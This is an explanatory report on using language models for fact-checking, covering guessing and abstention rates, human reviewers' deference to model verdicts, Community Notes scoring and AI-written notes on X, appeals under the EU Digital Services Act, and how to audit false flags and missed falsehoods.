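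Kotte found that a cut-off chosen on one dataset missed its target error rate on another in 14 of 16 cases. The tasks were not fact-checks, and the cases were hard because the model's error rate was above the target before it abstained on anything. Moving the cut-off after each observed result reduced failures from 60 to 4 percent when the data changed gradually, but it did not prevent the 14 failures, where the change was abrupt. This method also requires the operator to learn soon after each verdict whether it was right, which can take days with breaking news.

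A monitor that saw the right answer to every question did better in one respect, because it refused to certify any of the 16 cases. An operator could use a similar monitor as an alarm and send claims to people when it goes off. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, proposes that systems state which of their parts a guarantee covers. For news, they should also state which period the known claims came from.

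### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they answer questions when they lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 open-answer questions described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm takes all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, and calls the share it answered wrongly the "hallucination rate". This is roughly how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the knowledge.

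In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each guessed on 4 percent of the questions they could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. All three are among the strongest models available, so language models do not inevitably guess often. How often they guess probably depends a good deal on what their developers reward. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question.

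A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the firm's list, at 1 percent. The rate also doesn't show how many answers are wrong. For example, a hypothetical model that knows 80 percent of the answers and guesses half of the rest gives wrong answers to 10 percent of all questions. One that knows 30 percent and guesses a tenth of the rest is wrong on 7 percent, but it leaves most questions unanswered. An operator needs both accuracy and the guessing rate to choose between them.

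Other companies' figures may not be comparable even when they are also called hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2 percent within hours. Neither figure measures the same thing as Artificial Analysis's rate.

A question-answering test is relevant to fact-checking because a model that invents an answer about an obscure event will presumably also invent grounds for a verdict when it has no evidence. But the test contains no claims to accept or reject, so it can't show whether the model leans towards false flags or missed falsehoods. It also doesn't test how a model handles bad sources. A model might abstain when asked from memory whether Tannery Bridge closed, then find a two-year-old article and give a confident verdict. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, search similarly made GPT-4o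 abstain less often and give more wrong verdicts. To measure abstention in fact-checking, a tester would have to include claims that the available evidence can't settle and count how often the model gives a verdict anyway.

### Whether people catch the model's mistakes

Sending a claim to a person helps only if that person can tell when the model is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. People had written the claims to be hard to check. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. Another group saw two explanations by the model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table shows how often workers judged claims correctly when the model's single explanation reached the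 right verdict and when it reached the wrong one.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help at all. Showing them the passages as well didn't reliably fix this, even though they took more than twice as long. Arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but also less likely to accept a right one.

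People who read the explanation were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those who saw only the claim and 78 percent for the model alone. People corrected about a third of the model's wrong verdicts and rejected an eighth of its right ones, but because most of its verdicts were right, the rejections outnumbered the corrections. The gap between 74 and 78 percent could be due to chance, but there is no sign that human review improved accuracy. The reviewers' error rate of 26 percent is well above the 19 percent at which review stops being worthwhile in the example above.

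GPT-3.5 is an old model, and professional fact-checkers would presumably be harder to fool than online workers. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to spot. When people in the study correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, and a stronger model's explanations would probably do that less often.

A reviewer's own doubt might be another sign that someone else should check a claim. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* also found that wrong model labels misled crowd workers, but the workers reported lower confidence when this happened. A platform could ask reviewers how sure they are and send the doubtful cases to someone else. Si and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because their participants were usually fairly confident even when they were wrong.

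People can also give a correct verdict too little weight. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans judge factual claims and opinions, read an AI response and judge again. People switched to the AI's side in 21 percent of all responses. In the fact-checking half of the experiment, the researchers made sure that the AI was right, so switching to its side was always an improvement, and accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80 percent. The result shows that AI responses can change people's minds, but not that people accept wrong verdicts.

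Many people resisted correct answers, and after reading one they still made more than half as many errors as before. In about 10 percent of cases across both tasks, people misread which side the AI had taken. Responses changed more minds when they included more facts, figures and citations, and when their tone was plain rather than hesitant. None of these features guarantees that a verdict is right, so relying on them makes a reviewer easier to persuade but no better at spotting errors.

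### Accurate beliefs without lasting skill

Reviewers who see model verdicts every day might learn from them or get out of practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in 67 people over three sessions in four weeks. In each session, they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot running GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

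The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items discussed, but the gain did not carry over to new items. People who judged new items after talking to the chatbot were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

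The study provides good evidence that the conversations didn't build a lasting skill, but weaker evidence that they damaged one. Everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether people would have got worse anyway, for instance from boredom. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence may explain part of the fall. Before the study, they had also removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants never saw the kind of errors a reviewer has to catch and had little reason to practise doubting the chatbot.

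### Judging before seeing the verdict

People may use a model's verdict badly because they see it before they have finished thinking. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

Berger and colleagues calculated what the procedure would have produced on ten existing datasets, rather than running a live experiment. The datasets contain about 41,800 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. In 16 further comparisons where the AI also explained its advice, the procedure did clearly better in 11 and worse in three, in which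 people could barely do the task on their own.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was nearly 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People and the AI often find the same cases hard, so their errors can be related even when they judge separately, and the second person endorsed the AI's mistake about half the time.

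When the AI was right, the average gain was 10.4 points, so on these figures the procedure beats ordinary advice if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. This threshold matters for the review band, which contains the claims the model is least sure about. At the bottom of the band in the first example, where p is 0.5, a verdict of "false" is right only half the time, so the procedure would probably have no advantage.

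The dataset closest to fact-checking contains ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts on forty headlines, from the study by DeVerna and colleagues. The procedure did 3 points better there, but the plausible range runs from 4.2 points worse to 9.9 points better. It also needed a second person in 48 percent of cases, so a review that costs 0.5 with one person would cost 0.74 on average. Even if the final answer were always right, only posts between 0.74 and 0.815 would be worth reviewing. A platform might reserve the procedure for claims where an error would do serious harm.

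### Setting limits on deference

Deference means accepting a model's verdict without checking the evidence for it. An operator can allow it within limits, starting with measured accuracy. In the first example, the model should flag posts on its own only when they are at least 87.5 percent likely to be false. The operator could check this by having people review 300 recent flags from just above the cut-off, since including easier flags would overstate the model's accuracy near it. By the simple formula above, the model passes if no more than 16 of the 300 are wrong. Kotte's work supports this kind of check when claims stay similar, but nobody in these studies tried it on live fact-checks.

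The operator should measure accuracy separately for each topic, because a good record on sports results is weak evidence of accuracy on vaccines. Value judgements should not get an automatic verdict, however good the model's record. Researchers have found that accuracy varies by subject and region, but the studies here didn't test whether limiting a model to its best topics reduces harm.

Higher stakes should widen the review band. For a false claim about a medicine, M might be 10 rather than 1. With F still at 4 and R at 0.5, a person should check any post with a probability of falsehood between 0.05 and 0.875. These limits follow from the values assumed for M, F and R, and no experiment has tested them.

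The model should also abstain when a claim concerns how things stand now and its newest relevant source is older than the last likely change. For example, it could use a notice from this morning to judge whether Tannery Bridge is open, but not last year's guide. The LiveFact test showed that some models give firm verdicts before the evidence can support them, but it didn't test any particular age limit.

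A person who reviews a claim should see it and the sources, and record a judgement before seeing the model's verdict or explanation. This is the best tested of these limits, though only on recombined data and with an unclear result for news headlines. An operator could test it on its own staff by mixing in claims with known answers, including some the model got wrong, and showing the verdict first to a random half of the reviewers.

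## Checking verdicts by crowd rating, appeal and audit

Besides using a single reviewer, a platform can check a model's verdicts by having a crowd rate them, letting the people affected contest them, or auditing a random sample afterwards. Ratings and appeals mostly catch false flags. Missed falsehoods are harder to find because usually nobody is looking for them.

### How Community Notes scores a note

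Community Notes contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If a simple majority decided, whichever political side turned up in larger numbers would win. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, describe a model that avoids this by predicting each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

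Here μ is the general tendency of ratings to be favourable, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the model infers from who tends to agree with whom. If both are on the same side, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's own score, i_n, is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X shows a note if its score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint term is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets certain other conditions. In the original version, a score of −0.08 or lower meant "not helpful", and every note in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

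Suppose two notes about Tannery Bridge each get 40 ratings, 36 of them "helpful". For simplicity, every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and μ + i_u = 0.4 for all of them.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from one side | 18 of 20 | 36 of 36 |
| Helpful ratings from the other side | 18 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 90% |
| Viewpoint term | 0 | 0.49 |
| Note score | 0.41 | 0.09 |
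| Shown | Yes | No |

Note B's average rating was 1 on one side and 0 on the other. A score of 0.1 and a viewpoint term of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Viewpoint therefore accounts for most of the note's support in the model. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which one-sided approval produces a large viewpoint term and a small note score.

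The scores in the table are slightly lower than this arithmetic gives because the model pulls every score towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings exactly as expected. Note A's 40 ratings averaged 0.5 above expectation, so its score is 0.5 × 40/49, or 0.41. With ten equally favourable ratings, its score would have been 0.26, and it would have needed 36 such ratings to reach the threshold.

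A "helpful" vote can lower a note's score. If a lenient rater's expected rating is 0.7, a "helpful" vote is only 0.3 above that, which can pull a note that has just reached 0.40 back below that score.

### Fewer false flags, more misses

Wojcik and colleagues treated a false flag as worse than a missed falsehood. They designed the system to favour precision over sensitivity because they thought showing poor notes would endanger the programme's community and reputation.

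Some evidence suggests that the notes X shows are mostly right. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. Raters have also kept bad AI notes off posts. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one that dated an event in September 2025 to "after Trump's presidency ended", although Donald Trump was then serving his second term.

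Contributors can see a note before raters approve it, and they can take screenshots. In October 2025 a note by an AI writer wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, so it never became an official label, but screenshots of it spread publicly, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since disappeared. The AI writer later acknowledged the mistake.

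Because of this caution, X shows few notes, and shows them late. Laprevotte reports that about 9 percent of notes appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post. Earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that about 80 percent of a post's engagement happened before the note appeared. Writing notes faster removes only part of this delay. The R Street Institute found that notes that reached a verdict did so a median of about six hours after submission, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

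Many notes fail only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all the main conditions except the score. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 44 percent had received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, so for many notes "needs more ratings" is in practice a final rejection.

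Laprevotte also tested a looser rule on past data. The rule would show a note if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X had already shown. Of 857,256 notes, it would have shown 35,945 that X did not. A sample of raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had shown. X could therefore probably show more notes without making the average one less helpful, but the extra notes might be less accurate.

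Some notes fail because people disagree in ways that have little to do with left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had shown 71.5 percent of those that also caused little division on the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Adding the second axis to the model did not raise these notes' scores, so some may have been less helpful. Still, the result suggests that notes relying on health agencies or official statistics may be less likely to be shown, even when they have support from both parties.

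Elections are harder still. DiResta cites false claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral race. The claims began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating its figures. The agency, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed them, and fact-checkers quickly explained the error. Human and AI writers proposed notes, but none passed. DiResta concludes that raters may not approve a correction even when it is accurate and neutrally worded.

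NewsGuard found a similar problem on a larger scale shortly before the November 2026 midterms. It collected X posts that made false claims about the elections and found notes on only 13, leaving 93.1 percent unflagged, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Those figures imply a sample of about 188 posts. The 6.9 percent with notes is close to the 7.0 percent that Wack and Warren found among posts that Grok judged false. NewsGuard's sample was not random, and its figure doesn't show whether the other posts lacked notes because nobody wrote any, too few people rated them, or raters disagreed.

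### AI notes in a field test

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. GPT-5-mini wrote no note for about 29 percent of the posts because it judged that people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for about another 7 percent because it had too little evidence. The program submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and together the notes received 108,169 ratings.

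| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from left-leaning raters | 80% | 68% |
| Helpful ratings from neutral raters | 90% | 77% |
| Helpful ratings from right-leaning raters | 73% | 67% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Given "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human ones, yet X showed a smaller share of the AI notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. People could write a note on a post immediately, while AI writers had to wait until enough users had questioned the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes were written before the AI submitted its note. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and scores based on few ratings are pulled more strongly towards zero, which keeps them low.

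Two further comparisons suggest that timing explains most of the gap. Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, X showed 21.6 percent of the AI notes and 22.8 percent of the human notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, it showed 27.9 percent of the AI notes and 27.0 percent of the human notes. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the AI notes had no clear lead in either comparison.

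The AI notes' lead in ratings was also smaller than it appears in the table. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time. They preferred the AI note in 54 percent of the remaining cases.

The R Street Institute seemed to find the opposite. Across all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. But the two studies compared notes on different sets of posts. People can write a note on any post, including one that almost nobody sees, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. On the posts in Li and Bakker's test, human notes succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general. Much of the AI advantage that R Street found may therefore come from which posts the AI writers covered.

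R Street also found that, among notes that had received a final rating, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human ones succeeded. But only a fifth of the AI notes and an eighth of the human ones received one. R Street estimates that if people rated another 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, X would show about 6,193 of them, raising the share of AI notes shown from 18.0 to 37.7 percent. R Street calls this estimate conservative, but it is probably too high because it assumes that these notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate.

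Deleted notes make such success rates even harder to interpret. X's own Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes those that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but a deleted note never gets the status "not helpful". Miller and colleagues therefore count deletions and rejections together, as any fair comparison between AI and human writers should.

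X's writer has also largely overcome the timing problem. In June 2026, it submitted the first surviving note on 60 percent of the posts where another writer also proposed one. If Li and Bakker's experiment were repeated with that program, the human notes might well be at a disadvantage.

### Why "helpful" does not mean "accurate"

Both studies measure how much raters liked the notes, not whether the notes were right. The reasons raters gave suggest that AI notes do well mostly because of their sources and tone. In Li and Bakker's test, raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human ones for good sources, and less likely to call them biased. But they marked the two as "incorrect" about equally often, in 24.0 percent of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6 percent for human notes.

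R Street's larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Raters chose "incorrect" in 31.9 percent of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 31.6 percent of those of human notes. AI notes got slightly fewer "not helpful" ratings, so raters chose "incorrect" in about 10 percent of all ratings of AI notes and 11 percent of those of human notes. The raters may have been wrong, and many probably didn't check.

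The most common complaint about AI notes in R Street's data was "note not needed", which appeared in half of the "not helpful" ratings. In one case the AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found that their AI note writer also sometimes took satire or personal opinion literally. Raters who reject these notes catch a problem that a test of accuracy would miss.

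An inaccurate note can pass if people on both sides share a mistaken belief, or if the note cites a respectable source that doesn't support it. The original scoring system may have made such mistakes harder to correct, because it excluded raters whose early ratings matched notes' provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time. That rule removed careless and malicious raters, but it could also remove people who were right when most others were wrong.

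In a 2022 survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes the algorithm had scored highly were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim. This effect doesn't show that the notes are correct, and it is a benefit only if they are. To find out, someone with relevant knowledge has to check a sample of notes against the evidence, as the researchers did in the vaccine study.

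### When a few bots write most of the notes

CJR found in autumn 2025 that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the Community Notes visible each day. One of them, Zesty Walnut Grackle, was already the most prolific contributor, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). It also wrote the false note about the Boston protest. By June 2026, X's Community Writer alone was writing 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown.

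Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share of notes written by AI and the share written by AI and people together. X now also has collaborative notes, in which a language model drafts a note after users flag a post and contributors then rate the draft, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains. A count of AI notes that leaves out collaborative notes will underestimate how much of the text readers see comes from a model.

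People still decide which notes appear, but they increasingly have only AI notes to choose from. In June 2026, 42 percent of posts with a visible note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied, but it could also mean that they had stopped trying to compete with a program that often proposes a note first.

Shared errors are more dangerous when there are no competing notes. *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* reports that most of the dominant bots are built on Grok. If Grok misreads a source, several accounts may make the same mistake, and raters may have no human note to alert them. The raters, volunteers who spend perhaps a minute or two on each note, would then have to find the error themselves.

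There are also signs that people are contributing less, though the evidence is mixed:

- The share of new authors still active after six months fell from 63 percent for those who joined in early 2023 to 44 percent for those who joined in late 2024, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*.
- In 2025 the number of people writing notes each month was down 8.4 percent, according to Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan*, although it grew among Japanese-language contributors.
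- Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes, but warn that their data can't show that Grok caused it.
- R Street found that human output stayed fairly steady after AI writers arrived, at about 60,000 to 70,000 notes in each full month.

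Much of the decline in retention therefore began before AI writers arrived, so they can't have caused all of it. But they could make it worse. Laprevotte cites research showing that people are far more likely to write again if X shows their first note, and a newcomer's note is less likely to be shown if it arrives after an AI's.

A shortage of raters would matter more than a shortage of writers. The scoring model shows a note only after it has many ratings, so fewer raters would mean fewer visible notes and, at first, more missed falsehoods rather than more false flags. AI notes do use fewer ratings for each note that X shows. R Street counted 304 for AI notes and 908 for human ones, though part of that difference, too, probably comes from the choice of posts.

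A smaller crowd would also be easier to manipulate. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes, and other work in which accounts pretended to hold opposing views so that their agreement looked like consensus. Suppressing notes produces misses, and faking consensus can produce false flags. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, so the active crowd is already much smaller than the total membership.

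### Who can appeal

In the European Union, someone whose true post gets a false flag sometimes has a right to complain. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that restricts content because it considers it illegal or contrary to its terms must give the user a clear statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means to reach the decision. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". The user can also go to an independent dispute body under Article 21.

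Under these rules, a model can restrict a post on its own, and human supervision is compulsory only if the user complains.

The Act probably doesn't cover a bare label. Article 17 lists the loss of payments, the suspension of a service or account, and restrictions on a post's visibility, such as removal and demotion. It doesn't mention labels, and a label that leaves a post just as easy to find doesn't obviously restrict its visibility. A court could read the Act more broadly. The user's case is much stronger if the platform also demotes the post or hides it behind a warning, but the user would still need the platform to have done so because it considered the post illegal or against its terms. A chatbot's reply that wrongly calls a post false would be even harder to challenge under these articles.

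On Community Notes, a wrong note can disappear if new ratings lower its score, but only in the first two weeks after it's written, because X then locks its status. An author who finds evidence against the note in the third week can't rely on further ratings to remove it.

Nobody is notified when a false post goes unflagged. The Digital Services Act lets people report illegal content and complain if the platform refuses to act, but most false claims are legal. Someone who misses a vote because of an unlabelled rumour about Tannery Bridge has no decision to appeal.

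Appeals are also a poor measure of how often flags are wrong. Suppose a platform flags 10,000 posts and 2,000 of the flags are wrong. If 400 of the wrongly flagged authors appeal, along with 100 whose posts really were false, and the reviewers decide every case correctly, 80 percent of appeals will succeed, but those successes will equal only 4 percent of all flags. The true error rate is 20 percent, and the platform can find it only by checking flags that nobody contested.

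### Why misses cost more to measure

The hypothetical checker in the second section scanned a million posts and left 933,000 unflagged, of which about 2,000 (0.2 percent) were false. An auditor who checks a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts will find about two missed falsehoods on average, and has a 13 percent chance of finding none.

Finding two false posts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent of unflagged posts. Since the checker correctly flagged 18,000 posts, it could be missing anywhere from 1 to 27 percent of all false posts. The actual figure in the example is 10 percent.

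False flags are much easier to count than misses because the auditor only has to check the flagged posts. The checker raised 67,000 flags, of which 49,000 were wrong. An auditor would need to check about 137 flags to find 100 false ones, but about 47,000 unflagged posts to find 100 misses. R Street's lowest estimate for professional fact-checking is 20 minutes at $55.11 an hour, or about $18 a claim. At that rate, the first audit would cost about $2,500 and the second about $860,000.

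The difference would be smaller for a better checker. If only 5 percent of flags were wrong, finding 100 false flags would take about 2,000 checks. Many unflagged posts would also take seconds rather than minutes to clear, because they contain no factual claim.

An auditor can save money by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among posts that users questioned or that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 33,000 such posts contain 1,500 of the 2,000 misses. A sample of 1,000 from that group would find about 45. The auditor can then weight each group's results by its size to estimate the total number of misses.

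Auditors still have to sample the other 900,000 posts, which contain 500 misses. Otherwise they would overlook the cases where the model was confidently wrong and no user objected. Because that group is so large, it also accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. If auditors divided their checks between the two groups in the best way, they would need a little over 40 percent as many as with a simple random sample, which is a useful reduction but still leaves a lot of checking.

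Auditors' mistakes matter more when misses are rare. If a sample of 1,000 posts contains two real misses, auditors who wrongly call 1 percent of true posts false will add about ten mistaken ones. A second person should check every suspected miss without seeing the first person's answer.

NewsGuard avoids much of this expense by starting with claims it already knows to be false and counting how many have notes. This is a good way to show that a system misses many falsehoods, but it covers only those that somebody has already identified, which should be the easiest for a checker with web search to catch. Like NewsGuard's chatbot tests, it can't measure false flags, so an operator also needs random samples.

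### What an operator should publish

An operator should publish both error rates. Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged posts are enough to estimate both rates and precision. The table lists these figures and three others that readers and researchers would need.

| Figure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| False flags | Check a random sample of flags, including those nobody appealed |
| Missed falsehoods | Check a weighted sample of unflagged posts, and give the margin of error |
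| Abstentions and unfinished reviews | Count claims that got no verdict, and notes that too few people rated |
| Reversals | Count changed verdicts, and separate those due to appeals, audits and new facts |
| Time to correction | Count the views before a correct label appeared, and before a wrong one disappeared |

The number of views a post gets before it is labelled is a better measure of delay than hours alone. A label that arrives after six hours may reach most readers of a slow-moving story but almost none of a viral rumour's. For the same reason, the operator should also sample posts in proportion to their views, so that the audit measures how often people see an error as well as how many posts contain one.

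The operator should break these figures down by topic and language. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 7.76 percent of Greek notes, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. When they adjusted for the number of ratings each note received, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 percent, so the low rate came from too few raters rather than harsher scoring. The Hindi rate stayed below average even after the adjustment. X might raise the Greek rate by recruiting more raters, but the low Hindi rate needs a different explanation.

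Estimating a separate error rate for every topic and language would require very large samples, especially for missed falsehoods. An operator could instead audit a few of these groups thoroughly each quarter, starting with those where errors would do the most harm, and state which groups it had not yet checked.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation, and Article 42 requires the largest ones to break those figures down by EU language. But the Act defines content moderation as action against material that is illegal or breaks a platform's terms, so these requirements may not cover labels on lawful posts that break no rule.

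Outsiders also need the underlying data to check an operator's figures. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and its data, which made most of the studies in this section possible. Publishing them has also led to at least one change. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after public criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

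Meta publishes far less. Its dashboard shows only about 40 of the notes that raters found helpful in the previous 24 hours (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*). Mantzarlis used the data feed behind the dashboard to collect 6,519 notes over the month before the midterms, but the feed contains no rejected notes. The Oversight Board reported in March that Meta had promised data "on par" with X's. Until Meta releases that data, outsiders can check whether the visible notes are accurate, but they can't tell how many accurate notes raters rejected.
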